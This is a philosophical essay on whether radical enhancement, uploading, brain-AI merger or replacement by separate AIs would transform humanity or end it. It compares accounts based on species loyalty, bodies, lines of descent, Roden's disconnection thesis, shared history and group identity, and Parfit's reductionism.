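Unlike Williams's aliens, enhanced descendants would not come from outside. If enhancement is gradual, loyalty to the species might conflict with loyalty to one's family. A grandmother whose granddaughter has altered genes is unlikely to love her less or to think she belongs to the other side. The granddaughter will feel the same about her own grandchildren, so no one in the sequence has to choose between humanity and a stranger.

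### The charge of speciesism

The philosopher Peter Singer would call this speciesism. He took the term from Richard Ryder and, as *Science and Speciesism* records, defined it as bias in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The word suggests a comparison with racism and sexism, which Williams thought misleading. He observed that racists and sexists either give no reason for discriminating or give false ones, for example about intelligence. People openly give "It's a human being" as a reason, however, and do not feel the need to support it with others.

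Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replies that a racist could likewise treat "he's white" as a basic reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might work in an imaginary world. But Grau notes that Williams did not think this difference proved his attitude innocent. That seems right, so the charge needs another answer.

Pugh and colleagues suggest how loyalty to humanity might be defended. If two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, and you can reach only one side, most people think you may save your brother, but that you may not save one person over two because he is of your own race. The obvious explanation is that the bond between brothers is valuable in itself and mere membership of a race is not. So a defender of loyalty to humanity has to show that it is more like the bond between brothers.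 There is some reason to think it is, since the same loyalty supports human rights and protects infants and people with dementia, whom a strict test of rationality might exclude. It also need not involve contempt for anyone else. Grau, who accepts the arguments against factory farming, says that a nonhuman could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to a human's or higher.

If this answer works, people are entitled to give extra weight to the survival of their own kind, but not to mistreat posthumans or deny that posthuman lives have value. In the same way, a man isn't entitled to rob strangers to buy his brother a car.

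### Agar on what enhanced people would lose

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that an experience or way of life can be worth having for members of one species but not for members of another. He does not object to moderate enhancement, but he argues that radical enhancement would cut people off from the experiences and attachments that give human lives their worth.

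He takes an example from sport in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). People enjoy watching a great marathon runner partly because they can imagine running the race themselves, much more slowly, and have some idea how hard it is. A machine that covered the course in ten minutes would not interest them in the same way. A radically enhanced person might similarly lose interest in ordinary human achievements, including their own. They might remember spending years learning the cello but no longer see why anyone would do so.

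Bostrom's comparison with growing up is again the natural reply, but it is less convincing for adults. Species-relativism itself has a deeper difficulty. If humans are right to value human experiences, posthumans will be right to value posthuman ones, and from their own point of view they may be missing nothing. Agar can answer that the people making the choice are human and have every reason to judge by human standards. This gives them a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that those who accept will regret it.

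The loss would also be uneven. If everyone changed together, a husband and wife might stay close, but their attachment to novels about people who die at eighty would probably weaken more.

### Finneron-Burns on bodies

Cohen, Williams and Agar give reasons for wanting to keep humanity but do not define it. Finneron-Burns develops a definition using three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves a few survivors, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but are too few ever to rebuild the population. A utilitarian who adds up happiness will think this better than no one surviving, if the survivors' lives are good. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would see little point in such survival. Someone who works to prevent extinction would find little comfort in learning that a few happy people had survived. She compares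 humanity to a forest, which lasts only while new trees replace the old and needs more than two trees, though no one can say exactly how many.

The Stupid Virus, described earlier, leaves everyone alive but unable to reason. In Hell on Earth, people keep their abilities but all lead wretched lives because of, for example, a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not merely to continue. Finneron-Burns, who quotes his list of valuable human capacities, notices that this could mean either that flourishing is part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends when flourishing does, or that flourishing is what makes humanity worth preserving.

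These cases persuade her that humanity is more than a species. But uploads or conscious AIs could supply reason, culture and flourishing, so her definition requires human bodies as well. By this definition, humanity ends in all three cases.

Making flourishing a condition of humanity's existence has odd results. If the totalitarian government of Hell on Earth fell after a century and life became good again, then by her definition humanity would have ended and begun a second time, with the same families speaking the same languages. It is more natural to say that humanity had lived through a terrible century. The couple in Last Man Standing also seem to be the last of humanity, not its successors. Both cases fit better with the idea that flourishing makes humanity worth preserving than with the idea that humanity can't exist without it. The Stupid Virus is her best case, because its victims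 have lost the capacities altogether.

She accepts that anyone who includes bodies in the definition must explain why they matter, and she turns to Williams for an explanation. It may matter to us that humans rather than robots write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

So far this is only a feeling. Williams would say that every value rests on a feeling of some kind, and that it is a mistake to ask for more. If he is right, the boundary of humanity depends on how far people's sense of kinship extends, and it may extend to people who no longer have a body. A woman who talks every evening with her uploaded husband might feel closer to him than to any stranger with a biological body. If she does, kinship gives her a reason to count him as human.

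Agar's argument offers a better explanation because it gives a reason for bodies to matter. Hunger, touch, sex, birth and aging shape most of what humans care about, and a mind without a body might stop caring about much of it. But on this argument, bodies matter because of what they make possible, and a sufficiently good simulated body might make the same things possible.

Finneron-Burns also concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, but this does not follow from her definition. Humanity may be equally absent from an empty planet and a planet full of happy uploads, but most people would surely prefer the second. Loyalty to one's own kind gives humans extra weight, but other beings still count.

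### The four test cases

Both families of argument imply that humanity is replaced in the case of separate AIs, because the AIs have no human genes or bodies and are not kin to any human. Williams could add that people had a reason not to allow this, even though they allowed it freely.

Most of these writers give uploading the same verdict, and Finneron-Burns does so explicitly. For Fukuyama, uploads would lack the genes that produce Factor X, and the Vatican's theologians hold that a person is a unity of body and soul. Williams's position is less clear, because the uploads would remember being human and might still think of themselves as "us".

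Fukuyama and Finneron-Burns judge slow enhancement differently. Fukuyama would call it a replacement once the changes had altered typical human nature, though he has no exact test for when that happens, and descendants who kept every ingredient of Factor X would be a difficult case for him. Finneron-Burns's answer depends on which bodies count as human. She notes that scientists apply the word to the whole genus *Homo*, including extinct species such as *Homo erectus*, but she restricts it to *Homo sapiens* in her paper. On her usage, humanity ends when the descendants become a new species, while on the wider usage it could continue if the new species still belonged to the genus.

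In the merger case, people's genes and bodies stay as they were, and every child starts life with ordinary human nature. Fukuyama's and Finneron-Burns's definitions therefore imply that humanity survives, as long as people still reason and flourish. Agar would have more grounds to object here than in the early centuries of slow enhancement, since everyone alive might lose touch with what they used to care about. Leo would also object if people merged to escape human limits. Neither objection shows that humanity has ended, because people who merge are still living human beings, and their children could in principle decline the connection.

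## The view that humanity is a line of descent

Fukuyama and Finneron-Burns look for traits or bodies that all humans share. Hull holds that descent is what holds a species together, which suggests defining humanity instead as something like a family. A family may change its language, religion and looks over five centuries, yet it stays the same family because each generation descends from the one before. If humanity is like this, it could lose any trait and still survive.

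### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual and not a class. Gold is a class, since any atom with the right atomic number is gold, wherever it is and however it formed. Ghiselin compares a species to a business firm. A species has a proper name, and its organisms are parts of it, as cells are parts of an animal, and no one trait has to be common to all of them.

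A post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, *what is an individual*, argues that humanoids on a distant planet would not be *Homo sapiens* even if they were biologically identical to people on Earth, because a species exists only in one place and period. Aliens are a serious problem for a definition of humanity based on capacities, but not for one based on descent.

An individual can also change a great deal. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are one insect. Likewise, as the philosopher of biology Brigandt explains in *Biological Species*, a species can change through evolution without any fixed limit and remain the same species. He reports that most biologists hold this view, but complains that its philosophical defenders have never explained what makes a species the same individual over time. Unlike a caterpillar, a species has no body that holds together physically.

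The philosopher Michael Devitt (2018) argues in *Historical Biological Essentialism* that ancestry is only part of what defines a species, and that this historical part depends on an intrinsic part, meaning something about the organisms themselves. An intrinsic part might be needed because every person's ancestry runs back through apes and fish to single cells, so ancestry alone can't show where humanity began. This problem matters less for questions about the future, because we can start with the people alive in 2026 and ask what continues their line. But we still need a rule for when the line has stopped being human.

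### How biologists decide that a species has ended

Everyone agrees that a species has ended if all its members die without descendants. If they leave descendants, whether the species has ended depends on the biologist's conventions.

Suppose first that a species changes a great deal but never splits. A biologist who classifies by anatomy may give the early and late members different species names and count the early species as extinct, which is called phyletic extinction. Under phylogenetic systematics, the approach to classification biologists have generally accepted since the 1980s, a new group arises only when a line splits. A line that never splits therefore remains one species however much it changes, and phyletic extinction never happens.

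Splitting raises a different problem, because biologists disagree about whether a species can survive it. Suppose a species of wild cat lives across a whole continent until the sea rises and cuts off a few hundred cats in the east. Over many generations, the eastern cats lose the ability to breed with the western cats, which stay just as they were. Some biologists hold that a species ends whenever it splits. By their convention, the unchanged western cats belonged to one species before the split and to another after it. Other biologists would treat the eastern cats as a new species that budded off from the old one, and the western cats as the same species throughout.

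Brigandt uses a similar case to show that a tiger's species can depend on events elsewhere. If a distant group had never branched off, the same tiger would have belonged to the ancestral species. Under the first convention, *Homo sapiens* would end if a small settlement of altered people became a separate species. This would be an odd result, because the other eight billion people could go on exactly as before and nobody would have reason to mourn the extinction.

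Biologists choose among such conventions partly to suit their purposes. A 1997 count found 22 definitions of a species in use, and a 2018 count found 28. The Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered species by one definition and part of a larger, safe species by another. Brigandt notes that many people accept conservation as a legitimate reason for preferring one definition. So biology alone can't settle whether slow enhancement would end humanity, because the answer depends on a convention that people chose for other purposes.

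### Why interbreeding is no test for uploads

The best-known definition of a species is a group of populations that can interbreed with one another but not with outsiders. Agar used it to define posthumans, who would arise only if radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between the enhanced and everyone else. Even natural species don't always fit this definition. Different species of plants often hybridize, as do some animals, and many living people have Neanderthal ancestors. The definition doesn't apply at all to organisms that reproduce without sex.

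Uploads would be in the same position as those organisms, because they would have no eggs or sperm and could not breed with living people or with one another. Taken literally, the test would make each upload a separate species, which is absurd. The sensible conclusion is that the test doesn't apply to uploads, so failing it is no evidence that humanity has ended.

For someone who cares about descent, the question is whether copying a brain continues the human line. Philosophers face a similar question about reviving the woolly mammoth. A mammoth grown from preserved DNA might resume the old line or merely resemble the extinct animals, depending on what counts as reproduction. Uploading is further from ordinary birth, since an upload would inherit memories but no living cells. On a strictly biological view of descent, the human line would end with the last person who had a living body. *AI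 Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research aimed at preventing human extinction, lists the status of a world with only emulated humans among the debates it deliberately omits.

### Wide descent and the Wide Human

The philosopher David Roden has worked out a kind of descent that does include uploads. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he distinguishes the biological species from the Wide Human, the system of people and the languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals that serve them. Cities and financial markets depend on people much as an animal depends on its vital organs. People also depend on the system. For example, they can multiply six-digit numbers only because they learn written numerals and a routine for using them.

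Something is "wide human" as long as it cannot keep functioning without this system and contributes something to it. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and pet pigs are all wide human. Roden means only that a toothbrush has a place in the system, not that it is a person.

Roden includes technology partly because it helped make people what they are. When people began dairy farming, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and their genes spread. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that early symbols similarly favored brains that were good at learning language. Roden also thinks future descendants may arise in ways that have no equivalent in biology.

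He therefore defines a wide descendant as anything that results from a technical process caused by some part of the Wide Human or by an earlier wide descendant. Genetically altered children, uploads and AIs all qualify, as would an AI designed entirely by other AIs.

But a wide descendant need not be human. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has. To leave the Wide Human, it must be able to function and replicate without that system. Roden calls this going "feral". He noted that the AI systems of the time could not go feral, because they depended on people to build and maintain them and on human equipment for power. Today's systems are much more capable but still depend on people in these ways.

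Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, adds that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise a phone would become posthuman when its owner discarded it. He defines agency in its simplest form as a system's ability to maintain itself, which may be too weak a requirement. A bacterium engineered to survive outside the laboratory would seem to meet every condition if it escaped, but few people would call it humanity's successor.

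### Why independence and not a list of traits

Bostrom's vigorous 170-year-old is still human by Roden's definition, because she lives among other people and relies on the same shops and hospitals.

Roden has several reasons for not defining humans or posthumans by their traits. He thinks that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is. Biologists also explain the origin of new species by describing how populations vary and separate, without mentioning essences. And since no posthumans exist yet, nobody can check a list of their traits. Posthumans might come from genetics, robotics or uploading and have little in common with one another.

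Not every posthuman would be an enhanced human, either. Roden imagines people who share thoughts directly, in a rich form that does not use language. They might eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express, such as that Lima is in Peru. They would have lost a central human capacity and gained a capacity that humans have no word for, and it is hard to say whether this would be an improvement. The Borg, the villains of *Star Trek*, are a more familiar example. Collectively they have great intelligence and technical skill, but each individual has lost the power to reflect and choose.

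Traits matter in this account only for their effects. People who no longer thought in sentences might be unable to take part in human society, just as animals with incompatible sexual organs can't interbreed. They and other humans would then separate. Roden thinks the separation could take many lifetimes and might never be complete, since some people might be able to think in both ways.

### Is every AI a descendant?

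The weakness of wide descent is that it includes nearly everything people make. Any AI that people build counts as a descendant, even one that has never processed human writing. If this kind of descent were enough for humanity to continue, almost nothing could replace humanity except a naturally evolved species or aliens.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about the risks of AI, identifies four speakers who hold that machines can carry Earth-origin life, and with it the human legacy, beyond Earth. Two speakers see the spread of life by AI as protection against extinction, and one proposal is to send human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. But a time capsule only preserves a record of humanity, and humanity would still be extinct if nobody ever opened it.

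Roden avoids this result by requiring more than descent. The paperclip-making AI is a wide descendant, but it has also left the human system, so it is posthuman and has replaced humanity, which seems right. Still, wide descent is a weaker relation than biological descent. Children inherit genes from their parents and usually resemble them, whereas a wide descendant need only have been caused by some part of the human system. An upload that remembers its childhood and a machine that sorts parcels both count equally as wide descendants. Anyone who values descent because something passes from one generation to the next will want to know how much passes, and Roden's definition gives no way to measure this.

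Other writers doubt that there could be a break. The philosopher Andy Clark describes people as "natural born cyborgs", who have always built tools into their thinking. He regards smarter gadgets as "just one more move in an ancient game" and sees no posthuman future in them. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, accepts much of this picture but argues that if tools and culture help to form human minds, different tools could help to form minds that are not human. He adds that in earlier upheavals, such as the move from hunting to farming, no part of the system became able to live outside it. A break would therefore be something new, and the history of tool use can't rule it out.

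*The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, contains a better objection. Animals stranded on islands can quickly become very different from their relatives, but technology now develops all over the world at once and spreads fast. The reviewer therefore expects the strangest changes to happen inside the Wide Human, where most of the resources are, rather than in a separate enclave. This exposes a gap in Roden's account. Suppose everyone gradually lost consciousness but kept the farms and power stations running. Nothing would have left the system, so the disconnection thesis would give no reason to call these beings posthuman, even though most people would think something terrible had happened to humanity.

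### An independent colony

The opposite difficulty concerns people who leave the system without changing. If ten thousand ordinary people settled on Mars, their descendants might, after two centuries, need nothing from Earth and have no contact with it. In one short formulation, Roden describes a posthuman as something that began in the Wide Human, or whose ancestors did, and "now acts outside of it". That would seem to include these descendants, but it is hard to believe that they are no longer human just because they live independently of Earth.

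His full definition excludes the settlers, because it requires the independence to result from a technical alteration, and they are no different from people on Earth. But if they could survive on Mars only because doctors had altered their genes to resist radiation, their independence would result from a technical alteration, and a fairly modest medical treatment would have made them posthuman.

Roden's 2013 essay suggests a better answer. He writes that a disconnection could occur when beings can no longer form the kinds of association that humans form. Settlers who came back to Earth could find jobs, make friends and marry, with or without the treatment. History supports this answer. People in the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, yet when they met they could learn each other's languages and have children together, so neither group had become posthuman.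 A drawback is that this answer brings shared traits back in, since living in one society requires some common emotions and ways of communicating.

### Recognizing a disconnection

Roden now admits that his thesis has no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. The difficulty is with the idea of an agent. He imagines a being that could change its own structure in any way it liked, down to the finest detail. Concepts such as belief and desire might be useless for understanding it, and people might not recognize it as an agent at all. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews draws the practical lesson from *Posthuman Life* that people might not realize they were becoming posthuman until afterward.

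The thesis is also neutral about value, since posthumans could be better than humans, worse, or impossible to compare with them. Roden infers that people can judge posthuman lives only once some exist, and so have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming them. He answers the objection that caution should come first by arguing that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly all technologies. A milder rule, he adds, needs evidence of danger that will not be available until a disconnection is close.

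This is a weak reason to go ahead, because a person can be curious about an irreversible experiment and still have good reason not to run it. *The King of Weird Futures* adds that people already know some things that should guide them, for instance that any beings they create should suffer less than humans do. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that an agent need not be a moral agent, so posthumans might act effectively without responding to moral reasons.

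### The four test cases

On a biological view of descent, humanity survives both slow enhancement and merger, because every child still has human parents, however different later generations become from the people of 2026. The line ends in the uploading case, where people stop having biological children, and in the case of separate AIs.

Wide descent alone would count all four cases as transformations, which makes it too broad to be useful. The disconnection thesis separates them better. With slow enhancement, each generation grows up among the one before and the whole population changes together, so nobody leaves the system. Merger is an even clearer case of transformation, since people who have joined their brains to AI depend on human technology more than anyone does now.

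Uploading is the hardest case. Roden includes uploads among the possible posthumans, and by the end of the year they would have to keep their computers running without any biological humans, the kind of independence he thought AI lacked. But in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* he describes disconnection as "splitting off", and when everyone uploads together, no human society remains for the uploads to have split from. The closest parallel in biology is a line that changes completely without branching, which phylogenetic systematics counts as one species throughout. On this view, uploading everyone therefore looks more like transformation than replacement, though uploading only half the population might not.

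In the case of separate AIs, the line splits. People and AIs live side by side until the AIs can maintain and reproduce themselves without help, and then the human branch dies out. This is a replacement, even if the AIs are conscious, kind and devoted to the memory of the people who built them.

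## The view that shared history and members' attitudes hold humanity together

Parents could in principle pass on only their genes to their children. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, imagines separate generations of people, each starting from scratch and never learning that another came before it. Machines might, for example, raise the children and tell them nothing about the adults who had died. Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's verdict that the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

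These people would meet Fukuyama's definition of humanity because they have Factor X, Ord's because they are moral agents, and a biologist's because they descend from earlier humans without a break, so none of these definitions explains the loss. Finneron-Burns suggests that the loss includes people's connections to past and future generations and their knowledge of what those generations did or will do. This could mean memory of earlier people, projects inherited from them, or a sense of sharing one history.

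Frick's scenario removes all of these at once, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Knowing about one's predecessors can't be necessary. In 1900 nobody knew about the people who had painted the cave at Lascaux some 17,000 years earlier, because the paintings weren't discovered until 1940, yet both groups belonged to humanity. Adults had passed languages, skills and stories to children all that time, and these changed along the way, even though nobody remembered where they began. Frick's generations lack this chain of teaching, which explains what has gone wrong better than their ignorance of history does.

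### Inherited projects

Some of what people inherit is unfinished work. Knutzen (2023) argues in *Unfinished Business* that this is one reason extinction would be bad. He develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavors are still incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He compares it to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which runners who die early still share in the win if a later teammate crosses the line.

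He has in mind the value of progress toward a goal, in projects that are already "up and running". Art has no end point, so people can want it to continue but can't want it completed. He thinks it would be meaningful for future people to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe, even if scientific progress made nobody better off.

Knutzen contrasts his view with that of Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher who thinks people are attached to humanity as a form of life with a particular culture and history. People generally want what they are attached to to last, so Scheffler's view favors preserving what people already value. Knutzen's view leaves more room for change, since a posthuman physicist with no interest in human music or friendship could still carry the scientific project forward.

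Knutzen is explaining why extinction would be bad, not what makes humanity the same over time, and he assumes that the later runners will be human. But his relay race suggests that whoever takes the baton is on the team, and this is too permissive as a test of continuity. Scholars in Baghdad translated Euclid into Arabic around 800 and went on to extend Greek mathematics, but this didn't make Baghdad a continuation of Athens. Aliens who found a physics textbook on a space probe and solved its open problems would not become part of humanity either.

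In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that a future can be collectively meaningful, but disputes the conclusions Knutzen draws from this. Masny starts from Susan Wolf's account of individual lives, in which meaning comes from actively engaging in worthwhile projects one cares about. If the same is true of humanity, art and moral improvement should count as well as science. Knutzen argued that making sure nobody goes hungry, however urgent, is not a reason to keep the human story going. Masny replies that such projects also make a future meaningful, and that the reasons they provide never run out because the projects need constant effort.

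Masny also argues that humanity need not have started any of these projects already. Knutzen accepts that his reason for avoiding extinction would not apply if people had never taken on projects with a goal. But someone who has drifted through life has a reason to begin something worthwhile, and a humanity that had drifted would have one too. Masny also thinks that the length of the history does not matter in itself, and that billions of people completing science in fifty years would be about as meaningful as the same number completing it over five thousand.

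If Masny is right, the value of a meaningful future has little to do with our own past. Successors who began excellent new projects would provide as much of that value as successors who finished ours. Knutzen could reject the comparison with individual lives, as Masny acknowledges. But that comparison also shows why shared projects can't define humanity. A surgeon who retires and takes up painting is the same person, and people who gave up science for a life of contemplation would still be humanity.

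### How groups outlast their members

Over fifty years, every player in an orchestra may leave while the orchestra goes on. The orchestra can't simply be the collection of its current players, since replacing one member of a collection makes it a different collection. Two groups can also have the same members without being the same group. If the same eleven villagers form the football team and the volunteer fire brigade, the team can disband while the brigade carries on.

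Philosophers therefore look for something else that lasts, such as a set of roles with rules for filling them. A court stays the same as judges come and go because each new judge takes over an existing seat. For a people or a religious community, culture is a more natural candidate. *Identity, Culture, and Value* defines an identity group as one whose members value, and commit to valuing, enough of the activities and products of the cultures associated with it.

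Humanity fits neither model well. It has no offices, and babies are members from birth. It also has no culture that all its members value, and a hermit who despised every human achievement would still belong to it. Knutzen concedes that even science, his best example of a common project, was historically restricted to privileged classes in a limited range of cultures.

Sometimes nobody can tell from the facts about a group's members and structure whether it has survived, and institutions have to decide. International law distinguishes a continuing state, which keeps its treaties and its seats in international organizations, from a new state that succeeds one that no longer exists. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia claimed to be the same state under a new name. Most of the other former republics supported the claim, and Russia took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations,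 including the permanent place on the Security Council, without applying for membership.

In 1992 Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia, as Russia had claimed to continue the Soviet Union, but the other former Yugoslav republics objected. The Security Council, in Resolution 777, considered that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and said that the new one should apply for UN membership, which it did in 2000. Russia's case was helped by its larger share of the old state's people and land, though no fixed share guarantees continuity. The outcomes differed in large part because other states accepted Russia's claim.

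Whether a group continues can therefore have a workable answer even when the answer depends partly on human decisions. But the members' wishes may not be enough. Serbia and Montenegro wanted to count as the old Yugoslavia, and the United Nations rejected their claim. Humanity has no equivalent outside body to judge its claims, so if recognition is to settle the question, it has to come from people themselves.

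### Loo's desire-first account

In *On the Survival of Humanity*, a 2021 doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, Loo argues that people can't usefully discuss threats to humanity until they know who humanity is. Loo first examines existing accounts of group identity and finds that none can answer this question, because philosophers designed them for other purposes. Loo then considers an account built to answer it, but that account needs extra assumptions to yield an answer, and those assumptions cause further problems.

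Loo thinks all these accounts are "metaphysics-first", meaning that they treat the members' own perspective as irrelevant to a group's identity. Loo holds instead that who humanity is depends partly on that perspective. Two sisters might agree about what an upload remembers, how engineers made it and what it can do, but disagree about whether a world of uploads would be their people's future or only a record of people who had died. More facts about computers would not settle their disagreement.

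Loo instead proposes a "desire-first" account. On this account, who belongs to a group at a given time and what makes a later group the same one both depend partly on the desires of the group's putative members, meaning those who appear to belong to it. Loo can't start from the actual members, because the account is supposed to explain who they are.

The result is a procedure for deciding whether humanity has survived a change. For uploading, this roughly means asking the people who seem to make up humanity now what they want its survival to require, then checking whether the uploads meet those requirements. A population of conscious uploads could be humanity if people want only for their memories, values and projects to continue in conscious beings, but not if they also want children to go on being born.

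Loo therefore concludes that humanity can survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens* if the desire-first account is correct for humanity and we have the right kind of desires about what its survival requires. Loo does not claim to have shown who humanity is or whether it can in fact survive in this way.

Some philosophers take a similar view of individual people. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller survey theories on which being the same person depends in some way on desires, behavior or conventions. Other writers call such theories "conventionalist" or "practice-dependent", but *Assessor Relative Conativism* warns that these labels don't correspond to important differences between the theories. One version, in the thesis *Surviving matters*, holds that a community's practices concerning persons help constitute survival rather than just respond to it.

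The idea is easier to accept for groups, though Parfit's comparison of persons with nations and clubs shows that some philosophers would extend it to individuals too. Humanity seems to lie somewhere between a club, which would not exist if nobody thought of themselves as a member, and a sleeping man, who goes on breathing whatever anyone thinks about him. It depends on living bodies but also on what people regard as a shared past and future.

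### Whose desires count

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller distinguish theories that rely on private attitudes from those that rely on public ones. Applied to humanity, a private theory would make its survival for each person depend on that person's desires. In the uploading case, humanity might then survive for one sister and end for the other, which is consistent but gives them no common answer.

A public version of the view needs some way of combining people's desires. If the majority decides, a small shift in opinion could determine whether humanity still exists, and if everyone has to agree, a single objector could end it. A community could instead rely on its settled practices, but none has yet had the chance to develop any about uploads.

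It is also unclear whose desires count. Engineers could build AIs with a strong desire to belong to humanity. If the AIs' desires count, they help make the AIs members. If they don't count, something other than desire, such as ancestry, has already excluded the AIs. Loo's account allows for this because it makes identity depend only *in part* on desires. But the result then depends heavily on who is chosen as a putative member, and the desires of those chosen can't justify that choice.

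Later members might also change the answer. The people of Constantinople went on calling themselves Romans for nearly a thousand years after the western empire fell, while many western Europeans called them Greeks. They had a good claim to the name, because their part of the Roman state had never stopped functioning. But if a dictator killed everyone and built machines that sincerely believed they were humanity, their belief would not undo the killing. Similarly, if contented uploads decided a century later that the real humans had all died with their bodies, their decision would not retroactively end humanity.

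It seems better to give authority to the people who face a change than to those who come after it, because they know what they stand to lose and nobody has designed them to approve of the result. But people in the past would then have had the same authority over us. A medieval bishop might have wanted humanity's survival to require a Christian world, yet it would be absurd to conclude that humanity has ended in secular countries. Requiring each generation to endorse only the next would avoid this result, though a long enough chain of endorsements might end in almost any kind of successor.

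### Whether wanting to survive is enough

Members' desires can help to decide which real connections count towards a group's survival, but they can't create those connections. The members of a failing chess club, for example, can vote to merge with a club across town. If they go on playing there and think of the merged club as theirs, it is natural to say that their club has survived. They can't save it by declaring that it continues as a club in Oslo whose members have never heard of them.

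Facts also determine whether a desire is satisfied, so the desire-first account is not simply wishful thinking. If people want conscious successors and the uploads turn out not to be conscious, humanity has ended by the standard people set, even if the uploads insist otherwise.

This view could still make survival too easy. People who saw an asteroid coming might persuade themselves that all they wanted was for a library on the Moon to last. If the asteroid then killed them all, it would be perverse to say that they had saved humanity by lowering their standards. A defender could count only stable and well-informed desires. That would exclude a sudden change of heart in a crisis, but not a gradual one over three generations.

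The account is also of limited help to someone who hasn't made up her mind. She may ask whether uploading would end humanity because she wants to know whether to support it. If the answer depends on what she and others want, she still has to work out what she wants. Loo could reply that she was looking for a fact that doesn't exist and should ask which connections with the future she cares about. This may well be right, but then she can't use the continuity of humanity as an independent reason for or against uploading. The account is most persuasive where strong connections exist and people disagree only about whether those connections are enough.

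### The four test cases

On this view, slow enhancement is a transformation, because each generation teaches the next and the descendants inherit a culture along with their altered genes. They might forget the people of 2026 completely, just as people once forgot the painters of Lascaux. On Loo's account, slow enhancement would count as a replacement only if people wanted humanity's survival to require the present species.

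Merger is a transformation too, because everyone remembers life before it and can carry on with the same projects. Their children grow up among people who share that history.

Uploads have a stronger claim to count as humanity on this view than on a biological view of descent. They know the human story, seem to remember their own parts in it, and could return to their work the next morning. Even if scanning killed everyone, humanity might outlast its members as an orchestra does. On Loo's account, the answer also depends on what people want. Everyone in this case uploads voluntarily, but that doesn't prove that they regard the result as humanity, since some might do it to live longer while still believing that humanity was ending.

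The separate AIs are the most difficult case. Knutzen considers a chain of lights, passed from person to person, that forms a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. He agrees that making it would be pointless, but says science is different, partly because it gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. If unconscious AIs completed physics after the last human had died, their work would be much more like the chain of lights, because it would not give meaning to anyone's life.

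Conscious AIs brought up in human culture would have a better claim. Adopted children belong to a family whose genes they don't share, because the family takes them in and they grow up with its stories. If people had similarly regarded the AIs as their own, shared history and Loo's account would both support calling the change a transformation. If people had thought of them only as tools or strangers, the change would be a replacement, even if the AIs later called themselves humanity.

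## The view that the line between transformation and replacement does not matter

The definitions so far draw the line between transformation and replacement in different places, but the line may matter less than their defenders think. The best-known argument of this kind is about individual people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that whether a future person will be you matters much less than it seems to.

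### Persons, clubs and nations

Parfit uses "be you" in the strict sense of being one and the same person. A white billiard ball painted red is still the same ball, while a second white ball is a different one however closely it resembles the first. Similarly, Parfit remarks in *The Unimportance of Identity* that a man may expect marriage to make him a different person without expecting to die.

On Parfit's view, which he calls reductionism, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and actions. He thinks no further fact, such as the presence of a soul, makes someone the same person from one day to the next. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that such a group is called a copse, you have only learned what a word means. Parfit thinks that if you knew everything about a future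 person's body and mind, and how they were connected with yours, you would learn just as little from hearing that the person was you.

Parfit does not think souls are impossible. He imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior, and archaeologists who dig where she tells them and find the bracelet she remembers burying. He says that if most people had memories like hers, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memory. But nobody has evidence of this kind.

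Most people already accept reductionism about groups. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules didn't cover revivals, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty, because the possible answers are only different descriptions of the same events. He says the same about whether the French Socialist Party survived when it split in 1881. In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, he had already observed that no one expects "Is it the same nation?" always to have an answer. People find this much harder to accept about themselves. They feel that there must be an answer to whether they will wake up tomorrow.

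### The Combined Spectrum and the divided person

Parfit tries to weaken this conviction with a range of imaginary operations he calls the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to you. At the far end, they destroy your brain and body and build a replica of Greta Garbo at age 30 out of new matter. In between, they replace a larger and larger share of your cells with cells like Garbo's, so the person who wakes up has fewer of your memories and traits and more of hers.

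The person who wakes is you at the near end of the range and clearly not you at the far end. If the question of whether that person is you must always have a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the range a few extra cells make the difference between your living and your dying. No experiment could find that point, because what the patient believed on waking would prove nothing. Parfit argues that only something like a soul, which is either there or not, could create such a sharp line. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question has no answer, even though you could know exactly what was going to happen.

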